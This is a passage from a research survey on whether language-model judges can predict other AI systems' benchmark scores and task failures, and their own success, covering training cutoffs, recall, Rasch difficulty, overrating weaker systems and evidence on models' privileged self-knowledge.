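In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested whether names help a judge predict scores when it also sees other scores. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, then hid some and tried to predict them. For each hidden score, they gave GPT-5.5 examples from the five models whose other results correlated best with the target model's. The median error was 3.5 points with real names and 4.7 points with anonymous labels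 for both models and benchmarks.

Their statistical method, BenchPress, never uses names and has a median error of 4.6 points. It converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

x̂ = x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + uₘ · v_b

Here x̄ is the overall average, and x̄ₘ and x̄_b are the averages for the model and the benchmark. The last term multiplies two fitted numbers for the model by two for the benchmark and adds the products, to account for some models being better at particular kinds of task. When GPT-5.5 isn't given the names, it is about as accurate as this formula, so it may be doing little more than interpolating between numbers. Adding the names lowers its error by a quarter.

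Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid the names of models and benchmarks together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Results from Shan and colleagues suggest that the model's name matters more, since telling Claude which benchmark it was looking at reduced its error only from 0.141 to 0.136.

Ordering a pair wrongly matters little when the two systems' scores are close. BenchPress orders 84% of pairs correctly when at least one of the two scores is hidden, and 92% when the true scores are at least five points apart. A similar share of the language models' mistakes may be on pairs with close scores.

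### Systems newer than the judge's training data

A judge's advantage over ranking by release date shrinks for systems released after the judge's training cutoff. This table gives the advantage Shan and colleagues report, in percentage points of pairs ordered correctly.

| Judge | Cases and weighting | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Both test sets, each pair once | +16 | −7 |
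| GPT-4.1 | Both test sets, each pair once | +14 | +3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Both test sets, each benchmark once | +21 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch AI's table, each benchmark once | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Epoch AI's table, each benchmark once | +10 | +7 |

GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024. On later systems, it loses most of its lead over ranking by release date under both weightings, and under one it falls behind, at −4. In that case, an operator would do better to choose the newer system than to follow GPT-4.1's ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 keeps more of its lead, perhaps because the newest systems it had to rank came out only about five months after its cutoff.

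Claude's remaining lead is of limited use. On the 44 systems in Epoch AI's table released after Claude's cutoff, the lead comes from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against those of other developers. Within each of these two groups, Claude does no better than ranking by release date. An orchestrator choosing between a single company's new models would probably gain nothing from this kind of knowledge.

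Missing training data doesn't fully explain the drop, since the formula based on names and dates loses about as much accuracy. On the newer systems, Claude leads the formula by 3 points, with a 90% interval that reaches zero.

The dividing date is also less definite than it appears in the table. It is fairly reliable for GPT-4o, because Pęzik and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of the news dropped sharply at the end of October 2023, which matches its stated cutoff. But Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge dropped in February 2023 and again in December 2024, so it probably has relatively little information about systems released between those dates, even though they predate its stated cutoff.

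Recent facts can also reach a model through its system prompt, the standing instructions a product gives it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites a reported Claude prompt that mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Shan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 with its default system prompt and with a short neutral one. Its lead after the cutoff was 10 points with the default prompt and 8 with the neutral one, a difference too small to establish that the default prompt leaked recent facts.

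Published scores on other benchmarks predicted rankings better than any of these judges did, and ordered 83% of pairs of newer systems correctly. But a new system has few published scores at first. In a test on 27 newly released models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave BenchPress only results for older models and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this drop comes from counting each score it was given as an error of zero.

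### Whether judges underrate newer systems

A judge's sense of a good score comes from its training data, so it might underestimate newer and stronger systems. There is almost no direct evidence on this. In a pilot with 13 cases, Shan and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate the scores of systems released from June 2026 onwards. Its error was 0.30, barely better than the 0.32 from always guessing 50%. They don't report whether the estimates were too high or too low. The ordering results don't show this either, because they don't depend on how high or low the estimates are overall.

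Some indirect evidence comes from forecasts of scientific progress. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models when particular advances would become public, including many in AI. For advances after each model's training cutoff, all six gave dates that were too late on average, with median errors from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. However, the collection contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, so it leaves out some guesses that were too early, such as a 2025 date for an advance that still hasn't happened. This makes the models look more conservative than they are.

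Wu and colleagues also asked questions whose answers weren't yet known. They told models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of agents that operate a computer, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Every model predicted a date later than May, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. But the wait was so short that almost any guess would have been too late.

Predicting when advances will happen is different from estimating what a named system can do. A judge could predict slow progress and still rate a new model highly because of its version number. A simple, direct test for underrating would be to subtract each system's measured score from its estimated score and compare the average difference before and after the cutoff.

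### Recall or judgement

A judge may estimate a system's benchmark score well because it has memorized the published score, or because it can infer the score from the system's reputation and results on similar tasks. The difference matters when the task is private or new, because there is no published score to memorize.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested recall on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises with published success rates for 20 AI agents. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 first estimated each agent's success rate from memory, with average errors of 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points. Lorenz and Fritz then gave the models descriptions of the agents and the success rates of the other 19, and averaged the estimates from five prompts that each described a different security expert. The errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9 points, compared with 20.0 for predicting the other agents' average.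 Recall alone therefore does not explain the models' accuracy.

The correlation between estimated and actual success rates was −0.22 when the agents and the benchmark were anonymised, and 0.97 when both were identified. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' identities. A slightly negative correlation is expected from a judge that mostly averages the visible scores, because hiding a strong agent's score lowers the average of the rest.

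Lorenz and Fritz also found little loss of accuracy on agents whose results came out after the judges' cutoffs. The error rose to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 for Opus 4.1, but increases this small could be due to chance. This looks better than the results for newer systems in Epoch AI's table, but these judges could see other agents' scores, which could make up for missing training data. The agents' descriptions may also have helped too much. The one for Claude 4 Opus mentions a "higher success rate", which would be a hint if the judge saw it while estimating that agent's score.

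Shan and colleagues found that naming the benchmark barely improves Claude's estimates. This doesn't rule out recall, because the sample questions may already be enough for Claude to identify the benchmark. An evaluator also can't prevent recall just by instructing the judge to ignore what it has learned. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on forecasting questions whose answers some of them had already learned, with instructions to ignore anything after an earlier date. A 52% performance gap remained between models instructed to ignore answers they had learned and models that had never learned them.

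A cleaner test would use systems the judge knows and benchmarks released after its training, so it couldn't have seen the scores. Shan and colleagues come closest, with eight benchmarks from Epoch AI's table that were released after Claude's cutoff. On these, Claude's estimates explain 49% of the variance between systems, compared with 35% for the release date, but Claude orders only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than the release date does (90% interval −1 to +6). These results are consistent with Claude having relied on remembered scores for the older benchmarks, but also with the new benchmarks containing more recent systems, which Claude knows less about. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, so the 50 to 89% found on older benchmarks isn't a reliable guide to how well a judge would do on a company's private tasks.

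### Updating the estimate with graded answers

Once the program has uncovered some of the target's results, it can combine them with the estimate. Shan and colleagues first move Claude's estimate q a quarter of the way towards one half, as a precaution against overconfidence, and then treat it as if it were four graded answers. If the target has answered k of n questions correctly, the updated estimate is

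(k + 4m) / (n + 4), where m = 0.5 + 0.75 × (q − 0.5)

Suppose Claude estimates 80% for a system. The starting prediction is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 72.5%. If the system gets one of its first three answers right, the prediction falls to (1 + 2.9)/7 = 56%, and Claude's estimate has 57% of the weight. If the system has 18 right after 31 answers, the prediction is (18 + 2.9)/35 = 60%, and the estimate's weight has fallen to 11%.

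In simulated competition runs on benchmarks used in development, the estimate lowered the Brier score before the first answer from 0.250 to 0.221, but made almost no difference after about seven answers. The competition's trial runs on hidden benchmarks gave a similar result. Across 39 cases, the average Brier score before the first answer was 0.199, and the estimate reduced the error in 33 of them.

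Past scores alone give a less useful starting estimate. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, entered the same competition without a language model. They started from a system's average success rate on public benchmarks, gave it the weight of two answers, and updated it in the same way. Their average Brier score over the competition's six stages was 0.2003, slightly worse than the 0.1996 they got by starting every system at 50%. For 46 of the 79 cases, though, they had too little data on the model and used an overall average, which was close to 50%.

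Claude's estimate doesn't always help either. Shan and colleagues tested it on eight benchmarks that they had kept out of development and whose systems had names. It improved the predictions on five and made them worse on three, with no measurable difference overall. A competition run usually has only one system per benchmark, so knowing which of two systems is stronger doesn't help, and the estimate has to get the level of the score right. That level can depend on what a benchmark counts as success. Ergun and colleagues point out that in some of the competition's data, a positive result means that an attack succeeded. A system's good reputation could therefore lead a judge to expect a high score where a low one is more likely.

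## Predicting which tasks an AI system will fail

Predicting which tasks an AI system will fail is harder than ranking systems by name. A judge that ranks systems can draw on what people have written about each one, and a system's unexpected successes and failures partly cancel out over a whole benchmark. But a system's reputation is the same for every task, so the judge has to work out from the task itself what is hard for the system, which may differ from what is hard for the judge. Shan and colleagues found that Claude's ratings of questions explained far less than its estimates of systems.

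Exam designers separate the two kinds of knowledge with the *Rasch model*, which researchers now also fit to AI benchmarks. It gives each system s an ability θ and each task t a difficulty β, and sets the probability of success to

p(s, t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₛ − βₜ))

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of succeeding on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a task of difficulty 2. Abilities are enough to rank systems, but predicting which tasks a system will fail also requires the difficulties. The model gives two equally able systems the same chance on every task, so it can't represent a task that is hard for only one of them.

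Language models share many failures, so a judge's own sense of how hard a task is gives some indication of how hard the target will find it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked models multiple-choice questions about texts that give some familiar words a special meaning, and withheld the definitions. On one set, DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra failed, when 29% would be expected if their errors were independent. One particular mistake is easy to make on these questions, so the overlap may be smaller on other tasks. But *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) also suggests that models find similar tasks difficult, since the pooled judgement of 20 models usually predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgement did.

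### Forecasting scores from a description

Park and colleagues' EVALCAST contains 2,290 task descriptions drawn from 1,519 papers, each paired with a published score from 0 to 100 for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. A language model wrote the descriptions, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. In a check of 60 descriptions, 59 were properly anonymous and none revealed the score. Each description covers the task, the source of the data and how answers are scored, but includes none of the questions. The judge predicts one score for the whole dataset, so EVALCAST tests whether it can identify the kinds of task the target does badly on.

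| Forecaster | Scores to predict | Mean absolute error | Error of always predicting the average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,523 from 2025 | 14.8 | 23.0 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,523 from 2025 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 0.41 |
| Seven PhD students | 140 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 79 just published | 15.0 | 25.5 | 0.74 |

GPT-5's predictions have about a third less error than always guessing the average score. They have a correlation of 0.62 with the actual scores, so they account for about 38% of the variation. On the same tasks, the seven students, who specialise in language processing and machine learning, had only a tenth less error than guessing the average. Seven people are too few to show how well experts in general would do.

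GPT-5 probably wasn't just reproducing memorized scores. Park and colleagues collected its forecasts for the 79 results in the last row right after the papers came out, before search engines had indexed them, and the error was about the same. When GPT-5 could also search the web, it was more than 50% confident in 23 of these forecasts, and their average error was 9.3 points, so its confidence is some guide to which forecasts to trust.

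Ordering tasks by score is easier than predicting the scores themselves, because an error that affects two tasks equally doesn't change their order. GPT-5 ordered two parts of one benchmark correctly much more often than chance, and did even better when the actual scores were far apart.

Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors in predicted accuracy. In 34 of them, the judge's prediction was too close to the score from random guessing. In 32, the judge underestimated how errors accumulate over several steps. A target that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time, so a judge that bases its prediction only on how easy each step looks will predict too high a score. In another 22, the judge assumed that the target's general ability would carry over to the task.

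The predictions respond to the details of a task. When Park and colleagues changed only the number of answer options in 50 descriptions, from 2 to 20, the predicted scores fell by 15.6 points on average. The expected score from random guessing would fall by 45 points. But they didn't run the targets on the changed tasks, so it isn't clear whether the actual scores would fall by 15.6 points.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and both of its targets are older. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested current judges on a related problem. Language models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs that train machine-learning models for eight past competitions. Each judge saw the program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise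 or fall for 82% of the changes. It was worse at predicting the size of the move. Its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the outcomes, and when a change moved the score by two standard deviations, the judge predicted a move of about 1.2 standard deviations.

These judges were predicting the effect of a change to a program, not what an AI system can do, but the results suggest that current models also predict the direction of a difference more easily than its size. Accuracy varied widely between competitions. The shared variance for GPT-6 Astra was 81% on one and 2% on another, so an operator can't assume that a judge that forecasts well on one kind of task will forecast well on another.

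### Predicting with other systems' results in view

Lorenz and Fritz got much smaller errors by letting judges see other agents' results. In this method, called *leave-one-out* prediction, the evaluator hides one entry in a table of results at a time. On Cybench and two other cybersecurity benchmarks, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the actual success rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 points.

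Predicting an agent's score is much easier when the judge can see how other agents did on the same benchmark than it is in EVALCAST. Those results show roughly how hard the benchmark is, so the judge only has to place the agent among the others, which mostly takes skill at ranking systems by name. In one example, the judge reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than an agent that scored 38% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%, and estimated that it would score about 30%.

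The supplied results also raise the correlation directly. One of the benchmarks, BountyBench, has ten agents and three kinds of task, with average success rates of about 3%, 44% and 58%. Predicting that a hidden agent will match the other agents' average on the same kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79, without any knowledge of that agent. The two judges reach 0.95 and 0.97 over the whole table. But within a single kind of task the average correlation is 0.71, and it falls to 0.30 when the names of the agents and tasks are withheld.

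The judges predict better than the table's average does on BountyBench, where predicting the average gives an error of 12.3 points, about twice the judges' error. But other systems' results help least when the system being judged is stronger than any in the table. On CyberGym, the largest benchmark, the predictions were furthest off for an agent that had outperformed every agent the judge could see.

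On CyberGym, a prediction is a single number for an agent's success rate over 1,507 tasks, so it gives no indication of which ones the agent will fail. Lorenz and Fritz calculated the Brier score that results from using this number as the probability for every task. Over the three benchmarks, with CyberGym supplying 95% of the data, the score breaks down as

0.129 = 0.006 (calibration penalty) − 0.040 (resolution) + 0.163 (uncertainty)

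The predictions are well calibrated, but they remove only about a quarter of the uncertainty. Knowing each agent's exact success rate would hardly improve the score. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about which tasks each agent solves.

### Predicting results on single tasks

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which coding tasks agents would fail. They had a language model grade each task on 15 features, such as how much specialised knowledge it requires and how easy it is to check. Using tasks that agents had already attempted, they fitted a linear formula that converts the grades into a Rasch difficulty. The table gives the AUROC on the benchmarks SWE-bench Pro, which consists of problems in real software projects, and GSO, which is about making programs faster.

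| Test | Past success rate only | With graded features | Rasch model fitted to the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, other tasks seen | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| SWE-bench Pro, no tasks seen | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| GSO, other tasks seen | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GSO, no tasks seen | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The grades improve the predictions in every row, but the predictions are still far worse than those of the Rasch model when it can use the actual results. They also depend on information that an orchestrator wouldn't have. The language model saw the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code. On SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, the AUROC was 0.85 with all of this and 0.79 with only the problem description.

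The first column is above 0.5 because pooling results from many agents inflates the AUROC. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) measured this effect in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty yields an AUROC of 0.72. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark yields 0.81, even though all tasks within a benchmark then have the same difficulty.

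Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how well predictions rank the tasks within each benchmark. In their method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes out its reasoning about a task. The method then runs small open models on this text and records their *entropy* at each word. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. A fitted formula combines the entropy with other features of the task. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with actual difficulty when the formula was fitted using other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. Predictions from the length of the task's text alone had correlations of 0.09 and 0.10 in these two cases. In a second version of the analysis, the method ordered 68% of pairs of tasks correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones.

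Both Ge et al. and Krsteski and Meyer use language models to describe tasks, then use a formula to make the prediction. A model asked directly for a probability might be more or less accurate. Both methods give each task a single difficulty for all agents, so neither can predict a failure specific to one system.

Some failures have little to do with the target's ability. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents often failed. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them. One of these tasks leaves out information that an agent needs to solve it. The formula predicted that the task would be about average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. A judge that was right about an agent's ability could look overconfident on such tasks, as it could when the agent has a tight limit on steps.

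Predicting failures is much easier for a judge that knows the correct answer. On the questions with missing definitions, Wu and Xiao gave small models the answer key and used the probabilities these models assigned to the answer options to predict where DeepSeek V4 Flash would fail. The AUROC rose from 0.70 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.87 for one with 14 billion. Without the key, on the questions about redefined common words, a small model's uncertainty predicted the failures of two larger models little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52. A weak model can therefore help an evaluator choose hard test questions. It would help an orchestrator much less, because an orchestrator usually doesn't have the answer when it delegates.

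### Overrating weaker performers

People who know a subject well often underestimate how hard it is for beginners, a mistake psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. A strong model judging a weaker one might make the same mistake. Most of the evidence on this comes from models that predict how well human students will do.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from four exams. They gave the models the correct answers and compared the ratings with real students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5's correlation was 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1's was 0.44. The advanced models' ratings clustered towards the easy end of the scale, so these models expected students to do better than they did.

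How well a capable model does on an exam question is weak evidence of how hard students find it. On a US medical licensing exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, and GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics questions fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%.

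In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026), GPT-4.1 predicted whether a chemistry student would get the next step of a problem right, after reading what the student had just said while thinking aloud. Students got about 36% of 630 steps right, but GPT-4.1 gave them a 69% chance on average. When it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutoring program's feedback, its average estimate rose to 83%. The AUROC was 0.53 without this context and 0.57 with it, so GPT-4.1's estimates barely distinguished the steps students got right from those they got wrong.

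The answer format makes a big difference. When GPT-4.1 answered yes or no instead of giving a probability, it predicted success on 42% of steps without the extra context, only about six percentage points above the actual rate. The data come from just ten students, but the size of the difference between formats suggests that some of the overestimate comes from how GPT-4.1 uses probabilities.

Newer models are somewhat better at ranking questions by how hard students find them. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), ratings by Claude Opus 5 had rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with real candidates' results on two medical exams. The questions from the first exam are a subset of those on which GPT-5 reached 0.36. Comparing questions in pairs also worked better than rating each one separately. For the open model Gemma 4 31B,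 it raised the correlation on the first exam from 0.35 to 0.42, and 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave most of the benefit. A judge choosing which subtasks to send elsewhere could also compare them in pairs. However, rank correlations don't show whether a judge still overrates the candidates overall.

The results for students are a poor guide to how much a strong model would overrate a weaker AI system. Although both cases require the judge to set aside what it knows, a weaker model has learned from much the same text as the judge, and Li and colleagues found that models' difficulty ratings agree more with each other than with students' results. A question that depends on recalling an obscure fact may be hard for a student but easy for a small model. The judge may also have read about the weaker system's benchmark results, but it knows nothing about an individual student.

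Direct tests with weaker AI systems as targets are hard to find. EVALCAST comes close because GPT-5 is stronger than both of its targets, but Park and colleagues report only the size of the errors, not whether the predictions were too high on average. The common mistakes they list could make predictions too high, as when a model overlooks how errors accumulate, or too low, as usually happens when it stays close to the score from random guessing.

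Lorenz and Fritz's results are more informative on this point. Their two main judges had calibration errors between 1.6 and 4.1 points on every benchmark. A judge's average overestimate can't be larger than its calibration error, so the judges can't have overrated the agents by much overall. Many of those agents ran on models weaker than the judges, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. But the judges could see how other weak agents had done, which may have corrected a tendency to overrate such agents.

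If a judge overrates weaker systems, the cause may be general optimism rather than the curse of knowledge. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its own success on 1,140 coding tasks. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could ask a judge to predict both its own success and a weaker system's on the same tasks, then check whether it overestimates the weaker system more.

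An operator may not need the judge to predict what a weaker system will find difficult, because running a small model on a few similar tasks takes little compute. Attempts are informative even when they come from a stand-in. Xiong and colleagues had open models answer the medical exam questions, and combined measures of their answers and confidence with simple features such as question length. This predicted difficulty for human candidates about as well as a model's direct ratings combined with the same features. The rank correlations were 0.38 using the open models' attempts and 0.36 using direct ratings on one exam, and 0.40 and 0.42 respectively on the other. When the target is itself an AI system, the operator can use its own attempts instead of a stand-in's.

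## Whether models judge themselves better than they judge others

Running a target on a few tasks is one way to find out where it will fail. Asking the target would take less work, but this helps only if a model has information about its own chances of success that an outside judge lacks. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice in themselves without observing their own behaviour. A language model might have something similar, for example an internal sign of whether it has stored a fact. Or it might judge only from the question, and rate a question about an obscure date as hard for itself just as it would for any other system.

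### How to test for privileged access

Suppose models A and B each forecast which questions they will answer correctly and which ones the other will. Let S(A→B) be the AUROC of A's forecasts about B. If both models judge only from the question, each score should depend on how good the forecaster is and how predictable the target is, but not on whether they are the same model. Roughly,

S(X→Y) = skill of X + predictability of Y

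Both terms cancel in the average self-advantage:

D = ½ [S(A→A) − S(B→A) + S(B→B) − S(A→B)]

D is zero if the models judge only from the question, and positive if each has useful private information about itself. All four scores are necessary because one model may simply be the better forecaster. If A scores 0.75 on both targets and B scores 0.70 on both, A forecasts its own results better than B forecasts A's, but D is zero.

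However, a D of zero doesn't rule out private information. If A and B nearly always succeed on the same questions, B can use private information about its own chances of success to predict A's.

### Forecasting correct answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each target model wrote out its answers, and another model graded them against the answer key. Xiao and colleagues then trained each forecaster on about 10,000 of a target's graded answers. The forecaster sees the target's name and the question and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the target will answer correctly, and its estimate is the probability it assigns to "yes". The table shows the results on about 3,500 other questions.

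| Forecaster | Target | Correct forecasts | AUROC | Correct if always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.1-8B | 69.4% | 0.728 | about 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | 69.0% | 0.703 | about 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.7% | 0.720 | about 72% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1% | 0.737 | about 72% |

There is almost no self-advantage, since D is 0.5 percentage points for accuracy and 0.004 for AUROC. Llama forecasts its own results better than Qwen does, with a lead of about a dozen questions and 0.025 in AUROC. But Llama also forecasts Qwen's results better than Qwen does, so its lead seems to come from being a slightly better forecaster in general rather than from self-knowledge.

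Accuracy is a weak measure here because always predicting success does nearly as well. In a similar comparison of larger models, Llama3-70B correctly forecast its own results 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B correctly forecast Llama3-70B's results 78.2% of the time. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of the exam correctly, so always predicting that it would succeed would have been about as accurate as either model's forecasts. The near tie between the two models is therefore little evidence for or against self-knowledge.

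When the forecasters could also see the target's answer, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama3.1-8B about both models. It judged 75.1% of Llama's answers correctly, while Llama judged 73.0% of its own correctly. Checking an answer depends on knowing the subject, and Qwen does better on the exam. Xiao and colleagues give the same explanation for the larger pair, in which Qwen2.5-72B was also better at judging both models' answers.

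If a model has little private information about itself, other models' results may be more useful for forecasting its success. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models and compared this shared forecaster with eight copies each trained on one model's results. With answers visible, the shared forecaster had a higher AUROC for all eight models, by 0.041 on average. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own results, with an AUROC of 0.867 compared with 0.835. On Phi-3-mini, whose results it had never seen, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a forecaster trained on that model's results.

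The shared forecaster learned from eight times as many results as each of the others, which could explain part of its lead. But when Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they stopped improving, the shared one still led on Llama3.1-8B, 0.912 to 0.894.

Most of what the shared forecaster learned isn't specific to any one system. In a version that was given only the option the target had chosen, removing the target's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Names matter far more for ranking the systems against each other.

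What a model has learned about itself can also be out of date for the version an operator runs. Compressing the weights of Llama3.1-8B to four bits lowered its exam score only slightly, from 65.6% to 64.8%, but on 20% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. Some of this may be chance, but a compressed model that relied on knowledge of its uncompressed version would wrongly predict its own results on many individual questions.

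### Forecasting behaviour

The best-known evidence for models' privileged access to themselves concerns predicting what a model will do, rather than whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's.

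One explanation for the advantage is self-simulation. A model asked whether its answer would begin with a vowel can work out its answer and check the first letter. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) counts this as a kind of privileged access, since an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But self-simulation doesn't require the model to monitor its own reasoning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, without explicit awareness of how it processes them.

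Self-simulation helps much less with predicting correctness. A model asked what year two countries signed a treaty can be certain it will answer 1848 and still not know whether that is right, because it would need the true date to check. *Looking Inward* and the results on MMLU are therefore compatible.

Knowing its own behaviour could still help a model indirectly. If its answers to a question would be spread evenly over five different years, at most 20% of them can be right, and a model that knew this could lower its estimate of its own accuracy. But consistent answers don't guarantee accuracy, because a model could give the same wrong year every time.

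Even for behaviour, the evidence of privileged access is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers or the other model's. Each model predicted the effects on the other's answers as well as the other model did. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, other models could infer it equally well from the same prompt and text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even when those models were stronger.

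Without special training, models can be very bad at predicting their own answers. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a question they would get wrong and to supply the correct answer. One Llama model proposed "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin, but it answered correctly when asked.

### Signals inside the model

A model may contain information about its chances of answering correctly that it doesn't use when it states a probability. Researchers look for this information with *probes*, simple formulas fitted to a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to a model's activations after it had read a question but before it began to answer, to predict whether its answer would be correct.

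Probes fitted to a model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions with AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.8. But probes fitted to another model's activations usually predicted the target's success about as well. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models often succeed on the same questions. Any two of their three main models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

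To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. A model's own activations now had a consistent advantage on factual questions but none on mathematics. The advantage began around the tenth to fifteenth layer and grew in later layers. They suggest that it reflects whether the model retrieves the fact from memory, which differs between models, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure and is detectable from any model's activations.

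The advantage is small. On two of the factual datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The reported figures also imply that the three models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, so even a model's own activations barely distinguish its successes from its failures when only one of the two models is right. Xiao and colleagues scored all their questions together, so they could easily have missed an advantage of this size.

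### Projecting one's own ability onto others

A judge can predict a peer's results from its own only as far as the two models' results overlap. If a judge perfectly predicted which factual questions it would get right, and predicted the same results for the peer, it would be correct about the peer on about 80% of questions. It would be wrong on the rest, where one model would succeed and the other would fail, and these are the only questions where delegation changes the outcome.

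In practice, a judge doesn't know exactly where it will succeed, and it usually rates itself too highly. If it projects this estimate onto others, it will overrate them too. If the judge also estimates its own success, its error about the target splits into separate parts:

error about target = error about self + (estimate for target − estimate for self) − (target's success rate − judge's success rate)

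Suppose a judge estimates its own chance of success at 80% and a weaker target's at 75%, but they succeed on 60% and 45% of tasks. The judge overestimates itself by 20 points and the target by 30, so only 10 points of its error about the target are specific to the target. Those 10 points arise because the judge puts the gap between the two systems at 5 points when it is 15.

Experience does not easily correct models' overestimates of their own abilities. In their experiment with paid contracts, Barkan and colleagues chose the coding tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. By the ninth contract, the models had seen the results of all the earlier contracts they had accepted, but every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50%.

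Models don't reliably get better at predicting their own success as they work through a task, either. Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models through about 500 long software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they failed, so their AUROC improved early and then fell below where it had started. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after their first step. The models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

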